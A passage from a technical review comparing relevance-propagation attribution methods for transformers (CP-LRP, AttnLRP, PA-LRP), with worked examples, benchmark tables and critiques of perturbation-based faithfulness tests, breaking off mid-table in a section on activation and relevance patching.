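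Take attention logits of 2 and 1, which produce weights of about 0.731 and 0.269, and let the incoming relevance be 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second. Then

$$R(z_1) = 2 \, (1 - 0.731) \approx 0.538, \qquad R(z_2) = 1 \, (0 - 0.269) \approx -0.269$$

The two add up to only 0.269, and the bias term absorbs the other 0.731.

These numbers fit a complete attention head with a query of 1, keys of 2 and 1, and values of about 2.74 and 0. Its output is $0.731 \times 2.74 \approx 2$, and we distribute this amount as relevance. AttnLRP gives half of it to the first value and half to the first weight, then splits each logit's relevance between the query and the key. The table adds the relevance of each token's key and value. The last column shows how far the output falls if we remove a token from the head or set the query to zero.

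| | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| token 1 | 2 | 1.27 | 2 |
| token 2 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.74 |
| query | 0 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| bias term | – | 0.73 | – |

CP-LRP gets the effect of token 1 exactly right but misses the other two effects. Removing token 2 would raise the output, because the head would then attend only to token 1. AttnLRP gives the correct sign to the two effects that CP-LRP misses, but it makes them much too small and also understates the effect of token 1.

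In code the two methods differ very little. The softmax rule is the one that gradient × input already follows, so AttnLRP needs only the half rule around the two products:

```
def half(t):
    return 0.5 * t + 0.5 * const(t)

def attention_cp(Q, K, V):
    A = softmax(Q @ K.T / sqrt(d))
    return const(A) @ V              # weights frozen

def attention_attnlrp(Q, K, V):
    A = softmax(half(Q @ K.T) / sqrt(d))
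    return half(A @ V)
```

The softmax rule depends on a local derivative, so it passes almost no relevance to the query and key when a head attends almost entirely to one token. With attention logits of 10 and 1, the first weight is about 0.9999, and if that weight receives a relevance of 1, its logit receives only about 0.001. The value still receives its half of the relevance, so the explanation does not fail entirely. Yet setting the query to zero would cut the first weight to one half. Achtibat and colleagues discuss this saturation mainly for the softmax that produces the model's output probabilities, which they avoid by explaining the logit instead.

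### Same function, different scores

Adding the same number to every attention logit leaves the attention weights unchanged. It does not leave the relevances unchanged. If we add 10 to both logits in the example, they become 12 and 11, and the rule gives

$$R(z_1) = 12 \times 0.269 \approx 3.23, \qquad R(z_2) = 11 \times (-0.269) \approx -2.96$$

The sum is still 0.269, but the two scores are 6 and 11 times as large. Subtracting 1.5 from the original logits gives 0.5 and −0.5. Both relevances are then about +0.13, so token 2's relevance changes sign.

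Whether this affects the token scores depends on where the extra 10 comes from. If it comes from a bias in the key projection, the bias absorbs the extra relevance and the token scores do not change. If it comes from a component that all the token vectors share, the scores for tokens 1 and 2 change from 1.27 and −0.13 to 2.61 and −1.48, even though the head would produce the same output for every possible query. CP-LRP does not use the attention logits, so its scores would not change.

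Sundararajan and colleagues showed the same weakness with the two equivalent networks described earlier, and they call the missing property implementation invariance. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, found that the half rule violates it too, even for the product $2 \times 3 \times 4$. The output is 24 whichever pair the network multiplies first, but the relevances differ:

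| Order of multiplication | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2 \times 3) \times 4$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $2 \times (3 \times 4)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |

In the top row, the factor 4 receives half of the 24, and the other two factors share the rest. Setting any one factor to zero makes the output zero, so leave-one-out gives each factor 24. The rule that Achtibat and colleagues derive for a product of $N$ factors would give each factor 8 if the network multiplied all three in one operation.

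Attention contains a triple product too, of queries, keys and values. The softmax between them normally fixes the order, but linear attention omits the softmax, so a program can compute either $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$. You and colleagues built one small network of each kind with the same weights and trained them to recognise handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels. Both classified about 85% correctly. They then scored every pixel and measured the correlation between the two networks' scores, and between each network's scores and leave-one-out:

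| | between the two networks | with leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 in both |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 and −0.07 |

AttnLRP depends on an arbitrary choice in the code, and in this test it had essentially no relation to leave-one-out under either order. Integrated gradients passed the invariance test perfectly but ranked pixels partly in the wrong direction, so invariance alone does not guarantee a good explanation.

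A model with ordinary softmax attention runs its operations in one order. The dependence of LRP scores on that order is a worse defect in scores for words than in scores for internal components, and it may become more of a problem as LRP software becomes more general. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) applies LRP to each basic operation in a model's computation graph, using AttnLRP's rules for matrix products and the softmax. The program covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 architectures without any model-specific code, but its explanations depend partly on how a programmer happened to group the multiplications.

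### The test against leave-one-out

The more direct evidence against AttnLRP comes from tests on BERT, a 12-layer transformer that reads a whole text at once instead of predicting the next token. You et al. used versions trained to judge whether a film review is positive, on single sentences from the SST dataset and full reviews from IMDB. They masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the predicted class's logit, and correlated these changes with each method's token scores. They also measured the area between the two perturbation curves.

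| | SST: correlation | SST: area | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP does on the short SST sentences, but there is practically no difference on the full IMDB reviews. You et al. suggest that longer texts contain more words with overlapping information, which would make the comparison less clear. On the perturbation curves, however, AttnLRP is slightly ahead on SST, mainly because removing its top-ranked tokens lowers the output further, and CP-LRP is ahead on IMDB.

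Leave-one-out scores worse on the curves than both LRP methods, and on IMDB its area is less than half of theirs. It gives little credit to information that a text repeats. The curves remove many tokens together, so a ranking does well if it puts, for example, every statement that a film is dull at the top. The correlation of 0.52 therefore shows only that CP-LRP is better at predicting the effect of single deletions from short sentences, not that it is more faithful overall.

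To find where the difference arises, You and colleagues switched from AttnLRP to CP-LRP in only some layers. On SST, freezing the weights in layers 1 to 6 raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.29, and freezing them in layers 7 to 12 raised it to 0.55, slightly higher than freezing them in every layer. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results support this only in part, since the best correlation, 0.30, came from freezing the first seven to nine layers, and freezing only the last two lowered it to 0.20.

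There are two proposed reasons why the softmax rule might go wrong. The first is that uniform attention weights can be the default output of a softmax when nothing distinguishes the tokens, but the rule may treat them as evidence. The second is that a first-order expansion describes small changes, while removing a token is a large one. If several attention logits are large and similar, the weights look uniform and the derivative does little to predict the effect of removing one of the tokens.

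However, the experiment cannot establish that the softmax is the cause. CP-LRP differs from AttnLRP both in skipping the softmax and in giving the values all of the head's relevance instead of half. Halving the values' share at every layer weakens paths through many attention blocks compared with paths through the residual stream, and that alone could change the token scores. The experiment did not include a version that halved the values' share and discarded the rest, which would have separated the two explanations.

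The study by You and colleagues also has limits, which they acknowledge. They tested BERT and a very small linear-attention network, not a large model that generates text. Leave-one-out is an imperfect reference, because masked text is as unnatural as the inputs in perturbation tests. They did not try other propagation rules, and they offer no replacement for the ones they criticise.

### What each choice gives up

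CP-LRP can show that a head moved information from one token to another, but it cannot show why the head attended to that token, because freezing the attention weights keeps relevance out of the queries and keys. If an instruction in a prompt works by redirecting attention, the explanation will highlight the text that attention is redirected to and may assign little relevance to the instruction.

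Achtibat and colleagues also found that passing relevance through the softmax improves token scores. Their full comparison changes several rules together, but in one experiment, with Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia text, they replaced only the attention rules. The area between the perturbation curves rose from 7.85 with CP-LRP to 9.49. Llama 2 7B is much larger than BERT and predicts the next token, so this result is closer to what a safety auditor would need. But it is still a perturbation result, and on SST, AttnLRP did better on that measure while agreeing much less with single deletions.

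In the Mount Everest prompt, the question was how high the 1922 expedition climbed, and the model had to produce the next digit of the altitude. AttnLRP gave the most relevance to the token in the article that contained the answer, while CP-LRP put a lot of relevance on the start-of-text marker and on irrelevant words such as "attracts". One prompt chosen by AttnLRP's developers proves little, but an auditor would find it hard to use a large score on a start marker.

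Passing relevance through the softmax is less worthwhile in image models. On the vision transformer where the γ-rule raised CP-LRP's area to 6.06, AttnLRP with the same rule reached only 6.19. Achtibat and colleagues themselves recommend skipping the softmax in vision transformers when saving computation is a priority, because including it brings little benefit and adds gradient noise.

Work from 2026 has not settled on one rule. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, extend LRP to vision transformers that reduce the image's resolution in stages. They start from AttnLRP but replace its attention rule with frozen attention weights, because the softmax rule kept only 29% of the relevance in their test and freezing kept 82%. On one standard model the softmax rule was better at locating the object in the picture, but they still preferred freezing because the softmax rule's conservation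 error was more than twice as large.

That choice is reasonable only if the total matters in itself. AttnLRP deliberately loses relevance to a term that represents what the logits do not explain. Checking whether the highest-scoring pixel falls on the object is not a reliable test either. When Nishankar and colleagues tried AttnLRP on four of the newer architectures without rules for the additional layers, the relevance summed to zero, but that pixel was still on the object in 80% to 93% of images.

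DAVE, the 2026 vision method mentioned earlier, also freezes the attention weights, according to *Playing the network backward*. In biology, *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) uses the CP-LRP attention rule for one transformer and AttnLRP for others. It directly swaps the rules in only one model, which predicts how cells respond to a perturbation. The swap hardly changed the rankings, which had a correlation of 0.999 for relevance within the same cell and 0.946 across all cells. The choice of rule can therefore matter a great deal, as on SST, or barely matter, and there is no known way to tell in advance. An auditor could run both, since each needs only one backward pass, and treat any conclusion that depends on the choice as unproven.

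### Relevance for position

Passing relevance to queries and keys also raises the question of how to handle position, because attention depends on where tokens are as well as what they are. Without positional information, a transformer would treat a prompt as an unordered collection of tokens. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues argue in *Revisiting LRP* (NeurIPS 2025) that earlier LRP methods ignore position. Their method, PA-LRP, treats each token as a pair of content and position and gives both a score.

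Older transformers add a position vector $P_i$ to each token's embedding $E_i$ before the first layer. Here the proportional rule is enough. If $R(x_i)$ is the relevance of the sum, the position receives

$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i} \, R(x_i)$$

in each coordinate. In three sizes of a vision transformer called DeiT, Bakish and colleagues found that positions held 17%, 22% and 9% of the total relevance. An explanation loses this share if it counts only the embeddings. It loses nothing if it scores the sum of the two vectors, as Ali and colleagues do, though it then cannot separate a word's meaning from its place.

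Many current language models, including Llama, use rotary encoding, which has no position vector to add. In every layer, it rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position, so that their product depends on the distance between tokens. Nishankar and colleagues regard the rotation as a fixed linear layer, which passes relevance on and keeps none. Bakish and colleagues regard it as a second factor and apply the half rule. If $\tilde q_i$ and $\tilde k_i$ are the rotated query and key, the rotation at position $i$ receives

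$$\tfrac{1}{2} R(\tilde q_i) + \tfrac{1}{2} R(\tilde k_i)$$

This relevance arrives through the queries and keys, so the rule works only with a method such as AttnLRP. If the attention weights are frozen, no relevance passes through the queries and keys.

A third kind of encoding, ALiBi, adds to each attention logit a term that depends on the distance $i - j$ between two tokens. Bakish and colleagues split the relevance of this term between the two positions with the proportional rule, which gives position $i$ a share of $i / (i - j)$. For neighbouring tokens at positions 100 and 99, position 100 receives 100 times the relevance being divided. At positions 2 and 1, position 2 receives twice that relevance, although the distance, and therefore ALiBi's effect, is the same. The rule has the same problem here as with the shifted logits, because its result depends on the absolute numbers while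 the model uses only their difference.

Bakish and colleagues construct a one-layer model with ALiBi to show that position needs its own relevance. The model's query, key and value weights are all zero, and its values equal a constant. Existing LRP rules give both input tokens a relevance of zero. Bakish and colleagues call this unfaithful, but zero is the right score for the tokens' content, which has no effect on the output in this model. Their calculation also leaves out the softmax, which would make the attention weights add up to one and the output the same constant wherever the tokens stood. The example shows that the older rules cannot assign relevance to position, but not that they score the tokens' content wrongly.

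The experimental results are more persuasive. Bakish and colleagues compared PA-LRP with AttnLRP in perturbation tests, using the area under the model's output curve (higher is better) and a squared-error measure (lower is better). The table shows results from one of their two test procedures, and the other produced similar results.

| | AttnLRP | position only | PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews: area | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
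| Llama 2 7B, film reviews: error | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 |
| Llama 3 8B, multiple choice: area | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| Llama 3 8B, multiple choice: error | 66.4 | 61.0 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, next token: area | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |
| Llama 3 8B, next token: error | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

PA-LRP improved on AttnLRP in every row of the table, though only by about half a percent for the next-token area. On DeiT, PA-LRP did better when the least relevant parts of the image were removed first, by about 4 points on average for the predicted class. When the most relevant parts were removed first, AttnLRP did better in half of the comparisons. Surprisingly, scores based on position alone (the table's middle column), with no relevance from the content of the words, did about as well as AttnLRP and sometimes better.

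One explanation is that "position" is a misleading name for these scores. With rotary encoding, the rotation receives half the relevance of a query or key, and that relevance depends on how well the two tokens' contents match. The positional score therefore partly reflects which tokens the queries and keys connected, weighted by their effect on the output.

PA-LRP's results also depend on how it adds up its scores. It collects positional relevance separately in every layer, then keeps only the positive entries for both position and content. Bakish and colleagues prove that the propagation rules conserve relevance, but the final scores do not add up to the logit and cannot show evidence against an answer. Without the separate collection of positive relevance in each layer, the area for Llama 2 on film reviews fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. Across both test procedures, this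 reduced version was worse than AttnLRP on three of the four measures, so the positional rules alone cannot explain PA-LRP's improvement.

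## How well token-level explanations match model behaviour

The evidence that AttnLRP outperforms CP-LRP, and that PA-LRP outperforms AttnLRP, comes largely from perturbation curves. These curves are a narrow test, and other tests of the same token scores sometimes rank the methods differently.

### From a ranking to an area

To draw a curve, the tester ranks the tokens by relevance and records the logit of the model's original prediction. The tester then erases the top-ranked token, runs the model again, records the new logit and continues down the ranking. Achtibat and colleagues erase a token by setting its embedding to zero, so the prompt keeps its length. If $x^k$ is the prompt after $k$ erasures and $N$ is the number of tokens, the area under the curve is the average logit:

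$$A = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} f(x^k)$$

The tester repeats the process with the least relevant tokens first and subtracts one area from the other:

$$\Delta A = A_{\text{least relevant first}} - A_{\text{most relevant first}}$$

Suppose a classifier reads "slow but beautifully acted", and its logit for "positive" is a simple sum in which the four words contribute −3, 0, 4 and 1. An explanation that returns exactly these numbers gives the following curves:

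| Words erased | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 2 | −2 | −3 | −3 | −1.5 |
| Least relevant first | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The area between them is 5.5. The lower row rises at first because erasing "slow" removes evidence against the prediction. A method that reported only the size of each contribution would rank "slow" second, and its area would be 2. Methods that separate evidence for an output from evidence against it therefore score higher on this measure.

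The area depends only on the order of the tokens. Scores of 400, 3, 2 and 1 for "beautifully", "acted", "but" and "slow" would also give an area of 5.5, although their sizes are far off and the sign for "slow" is wrong. A random order gives an area of about zero on average. The area is measured in logits, so an area of 10 on one task does not indicate a better explanation than an area of 2 on another.

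### The 2024 benchmark

Achtibat and colleagues ran this test with Llama 2 7B on 4,000 samples from each of two datasets. For IMDB film reviews, they trained one linear layer on top of the frozen model to classify the reviews, with 93% accuracy. For Wikipedia, the model predicted the next token from the first 512 tokens of an article.

Several of the competing methods use attention. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers to trace how information moves between tokens, and a gradient-weighted version also accounts for the output being explained. AtMan suppresses the attention to a token and measures the effect on the output. SmoothGrad instead averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

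| Area between the curves | IMDB | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP performed best on both IMDB and Wikipedia, by margins much larger than the standard errors, which were at most 0.15. Its lead over gradient-weighted rollout was 55% on IMDB but only 12% on Wikipedia. Gradient × input was barely better than chance, which shows how much difference the modified rules make.

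The benchmark also included question answering on SQuAD v2, where people have marked the answer in a passage. Achtibat and colleagues recorded how often the most relevant token lay inside the marked answer. They also measured the overlap between the answer and all tokens with positive relevance, dividing the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one.

| | Mixtral 8x7b: top token | Mixtral 8x7b: overlap | Flan-T5-XL: top token | Flan-T5-XL: overlap |
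|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| AtMan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| AttnLRP | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

On Mixtral, AttnLRP was best at finding a token in the answer, but AtMan was better at covering the answer without marking other text. AtMan did worse than random on the film reviews, so testing it on a single benchmark could have been misleading.

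More than half of AttnLRP's lead of 46 percentage points over CP-LRP on Mixtral comes from its rules for gated MLPs and for the router that selects experts, rather than from passing relevance through the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues replaced CP-LRP's rules with AttnLRP's one layer type at a time. The attention rules raised top-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70, the gated-MLP rule raised it to 0.78, and the router rule raised it to 0.96. Ali and colleagues' original CP-LRP rules did not cover gated MLPs or routers, so Achtibat and colleagues extended them by freezing the gates and the routing weights. The two methods were nearly equal on Flan-T5-XL, which has neither component. On Llama 2, the gated-MLP rule accounted for about half of the improvement in the area between the curves.

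### Grammar as the reference

Arras and colleagues tested explanations without erasing any of the input. They used about 29,000 natural sentences in which a model must choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and explained the difference between the logits of the two forms. In a sentence such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the explanation should point to "keys", because an English verb agrees with its subject. They identified the subjects with a parser and counted only sentences where the model chose the correct form.

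They compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP with two gradient methods and with ALTI-Logit, which splits the logit among the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. ALTI-Logit traces the attention part back to the tokens but does not trace the MLP part back through the MLPs. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

| | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
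|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Size of gradient | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

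AttnLRP was clearly best on the Llama models, which are closest in design to current language models. On GPT-2, ALTI-Logit was best and CP-LRP beat AttnLRP. Arras and colleagues could not explain this reversal between models built from similar parts. On BERT, AttnLRP beat CP-LRP, although You and colleagues found CP-LRP closer to leave-one-out on film reviews with that model.

The study's other measures mostly agreed with this one. But on both GPT-2 models, CP-LRP placed a slightly larger fraction of its positive relevance on the subject than ALTI-Logit did, and on BERT base, the size of the gradient gave the subject a slightly better average rank than AttnLRP did.

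One measure almost reversed the ranking of the methods. It counted a token as correct if its relevance was positive inside the subject, or zero or negative outside it. Gradient × input came first on every model, scoring 0.50 to 0.61, while AttnLRP scored 0.33 to 0.41 and random numbers scored 0.50. Arras and colleagues reject the measure's assumption that relevance should change sign at the edge of the subject. The size of the gradient is never negative, so it marks every token as part of the subject and is correct only for the subject's own tokens. On BERT this gave it a score of 0.041, regardless of how well it ranked the tokens.

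References based on grammar can also be wrong. Arras and colleagues found that an earlier benchmark had used the first subject in each sentence as the reference, even when the verb belonged to a different subject. Correcting this raised ALTI-Logit's score for GPT-2 small on one measure from about 0.60 to 0.81.

Even with perfect labels, the test measures plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what a person would consider a good reason. In "The keys to the cabinets are on the table", a model could choose "are" because "cabinets" is the nearest noun. An explanation that revealed this would be faithful but would fail the test.

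### Results on newer models

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Llama 3.1 8B. Its method, LTP, uses adjustable weights to divide relevance between content (the values and the ungated factor of the MLP) and control (the queries, keys and gates). By default, each side gets half, and the queries and keys share attention's control half equally. With these weights, LTP's formulas are the same as AttnLRP's, so the results amount to a test of AttnLRP's rules on a newer model, although the main comparison has no separate entry for AttnLRP.

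In the main test, Jantsch and colleagues set the highest-ranked tokens to zero and measured how far the probability of the correct next token fell. They then kept only the highest-ranked tokens and measured how much of the probability remained. The table gives the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves, and higher values are better.

| | factual completion | question answering | film reviews |
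|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention weight | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

The rules did best on all three tasks, and Jantsch and colleagues report the same ordering on other models, including Qwen and Mistral. The rules' advantage was largest on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. For question answering, the average attention weight on each token was almost as good.

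On the factual task, Jantsch and colleagues also varied how much weight went to content and how much to the queries, keys and gates. Putting all of it on content gives CP-LRP with frozen gates, and splitting it equally gives AttnLRP. Token scores were most faithful with 50% to 70% of the weight on content. In the dispute over the softmax, this supports passing relevance to the queries, keys and gates, about as much as AttnLRP does or somewhat less.

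The relevance scores were the most faithful in the comparison, even though their sum was far from the logit. On 200 factual prompts, the sum missed the logit by about 73% of its size, because the bias term in the softmax rule absorbs roughly 2.3% of the relevance in each layer. The error for gradient × input was 101%, as expected if normalisation reduces the total to almost nothing.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compares AttnLRP and CP-LRP on 60 cases where language models failed on realistic benchmarks. The two methods performed comparably in its perturbation test, and the paper concludes that either would work for diagnosing failures. It describes this as consistent with the small gap in the 2024 benchmark, but that gap was small only on Flan-T5-XL, not on Llama 2 or Mixtral. Sixty cases are too few to overturn the earlier result, though they suggest that the choice of attention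 rule often matters less in practice than it did in the Mixtral results.

### What happens when a token is erased

Setting a token's embedding to zero does not remove the token from a model such as Llama. In the first layer, the erased position's query, key and value are all zero. Its attention logit is then 0, which still gives it some weight, so other positions give part of their attention to a zero value. The erased position attends equally to every position it can access and receives the average of their values, which means it is no longer blank by the second layer. No natural text puts the model in this state, so a drop in the output logit may partly reflect the unfamiliar input.

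Comparing the two erasure orders helps correct for the general damage that erasing tokens does. If erasing any ten tokens did the same damage, it would lower both curves equally and cancel out in the difference between them. It does not cancel out when it depends on which tokens are erased. Erasing a start marker or the final words of a question could disrupt the model far more than erasing ten adjectives, and a method that ranked those tokens highly would score better as a result.

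The replacement value matters too. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that masking a token and replacing it can give different results, and recommends comparing methods only under identical perturbations. Even a shared replacement can favour some methods. Achtibat and colleagues derive the half rule by comparing each factor with zero, and their test also sets embeddings to zero, so that test may suit AttnLRP better than one that substitutes other words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many attribution failures to unstated choices, including the baseline and the type of perturbation.

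Retraining the model on erased inputs would make them more familiar to it. Image researchers have tried this, but it is impractical for a large language model, and the retrained model is no longer the one being examined. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) notes that integrated gradients scored worse than random in such a test, as did guided backpropagation, a method known to ignore the model's last layers.

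Another approach, used in the Soft-NS and Soft-NC tests, is to erase tokens at random, with probabilities set by their scores. A token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being kept when the tester keeps important tokens, and a 20% chance when the tester removes them. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a method with higher scores overall keeps more of the text, which alone can raise its result. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 on Soft-NS, while integrated gradients kept 18 words and got 0.089.

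Their correction raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average chance of survival is the same for every method:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens and $\pi$ is the target, which the tester varies from 0.05 to 0.95. After the correction, random scores came last on the film reviews when the tester kept important tokens. The results were still odd when the tester removed important tokens. For one of the two models tested, random scores averaged 0.499 over five datasets, the same as integrated gradients and slightly above gradient × input at 0.493. In the curves that Huang and Chan discuss, most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about one half. They did not test LRP, so how well it does on this measure is unknown.

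The flaw affects at least one claim that a newer method outperforms older ones. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that its method has the highest Soft-NC and Soft-NS scores for every model and task it covers, in one case more than twice those of the next best method. It is unclear how much of that lead would remain if every method kept the same amount of text.

Huang and Chan also distinguish two versions of the test. After tokens are removed, the model either recomputes its attention weights or keeps those from the full text, so that only the loss of content affects the output. Keeping the weights fixed matches CP-LRP's own assumption, while recomputing them suits AttnLRP better. A comparison that uses only one version may favour the method that shares its assumption about attention.

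### Marked answers and the model's own answers

Comparing explanations with human labels avoids unnatural inputs but relies on the assumption that the model used the same evidence as the person who labelled the text. Achtibat and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly, but acknowledge that even then the model may have relied on more than the labelled words. For example, Mixtral could have learned the date of a famous battle in training and barely use the date in the passage. A faithful explanation would then give that date little relevance and score poorly against the labels.

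Lee and Millan Arias tested how often the token to which their LRP program gave the most relevance was inside the answer. With RoBERTa-large, it was inside the model's own answer in 97.5% of cases and inside the answer that people had marked in 93.7%. For Flan-T5-large, the figures were 98.6% and 95.1%. The model's own answer is the better reference, because an explanation that highlights the right answer when the model gives a wrong one is not faithful. But this test is easy to pass for RoBERTa-large, which answers by scoring positions in the passage. The residual stream runs directly from each position's token to that position's score, so some relevance on the chosen words is almost inevitable.

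### Do the scores depend on the whole model?

An explanation can look convincing and have little to do with the prediction. Sixt and colleagues found that, for many LRP variants, heatmaps for image networks hardly changed when they randomized the parameters of the later layers or explained a different class. For a picture containing a cat and a dog, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

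The cause is the way these variants treat negative contributions. The $z^+$ rule, the simplest of them, passes relevance only along positive contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{\max(0, a_i w_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0, a_k w_{kj})} \, R_j$$

Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one. A rank-one matrix maps every vector to the same pattern, apart from scale and sign. The later layers determine the vector that enters the product, so they lose almost all influence on the heatmap.

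Two small matrices show the difference between this and a rule that keeps negative contributions:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both $P$ and $S$ conserve relevance, since each column adds up to 1. Suppose one output starts with relevance (1, 0) and another with (0, 1). After five layers of $P$, the results are about (0.5002, 0.4998) and (0.4998, 0.5002), which are almost identical. After five layers of $S$, they are (16.5, −15.5) and (−15.5, 16.5), which are easy to distinguish, but the scores are many times larger than the original relevance and nearly cancel. Sixt and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in practice, as variants with enough negative relevance to keep outputs distinguishable produced noisy heatmaps.

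The rules used for language models are at less risk of converging to a fixed pattern. Sixt and colleagues found that the ε-rule, which keeps negative contributions, did not converge in this way. CP-LRP and AttnLRP also pass relevance through weight matrices that contain negative numbers, so the convergence theorem does not cover them. Convergence is more of a concern for the γ-rule in vision transformers, because this rule approaches the $z^+$ rule for neurons with positive output as γ grows.

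Using the ε-rule does not guarantee that a heatmap depends on the parameters of the later layers, however. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies the rule to an image network after rewriting the network as a difference of monotone parts. After the parameters of the last three layers were randomised, the rank correlation between the old and new heatmaps was about 1.00. The paper attributes this to diminishing gradients. The result also fits the theorem, because a part whose output can only rise with its inputs has no negative derivatives. The mixture of signs in an ordinary network protects the ε-rule from this problem.

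*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method may fail a randomisation test for reasons other than ignoring the model's parameters. Some earlier tests discarded the signs of the scores, which can hide a real change, and results vary with the model and the task. Passing is also only weak evidence that a method is faithful. Gradient × input depends on every layer, yet it performed close to random on Llama 2.

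Sixt and colleagues tested only image networks, so their results are not direct evidence about language models. In the verb experiment of Arras and colleagues, AttnLRP on Llama 3.2 placed the verb's subject among the top two tokens 88% of the time. This is some indirect evidence that the pattern depends on the output being explained, since a pattern that was the same for every output would be unlikely to score that high. But a general preference for nouns could explain part of the result. A more direct check is to explain two different next tokens for the same prompt and compare the patterns, which takes one additional backward pass.

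## Estimating the effect of internal components

Token scores show which words in a prompt mattered, but not which attention heads or MLPs used them. Activation patching can test each component directly, but it needs a separate forward pass for each one. Attribution patching and relevance patching (RelP) avoid these separate passes by estimating the results, but the estimates can be wrong.

### Three formulas for one effect

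Let $a$ be a component's activation on the original prompt and $a'$ its activation on a second prompt. Let $f(a)$ be the output score, usually a difference between two logits, with everything else in the original run left to respond normally. For $N$ components and one pair of prompts, the three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Effect of the component | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
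| Activation patching | $f(a') - f(a)$ | $N + 2$ | 0 |
| Attribution patching | $(a' - a)^\top \, \partial f / \partial a$ | 2 | 1 |
| RelP | $(a' - a)^\top \rho$ | 2 | 1 |

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, so patching each of them once takes 1,026 forward passes per prompt pair, including one unpatched pass for each prompt. Attribution patching instead estimates the effects using the gradient of the score at the original activation. RelP replaces this gradient with $\rho$, the coefficient by which LRP multiplies an activation to get its relevance. In practice $\rho$ is also a gradient, computed after freezing quantities such as normalisation factors.

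A small normalisation step shows how a gradient can mislead. For a vector with two entries, the first normalised coordinate is

$$y_1 = \frac{x_1}{\sqrt{(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2}}$$

This can never exceed $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$. At $x = (10, 1)$ it is already 1.407, so it is almost saturated, and its slope with respect to $x_1$ is only 0.0014. If we freeze the denominator, the coefficient is 0.141, about 100 times larger. Suppose that a component supplies $x_1$ and we replace its value of 10:

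| New value of $x_1$ | Activation patching | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
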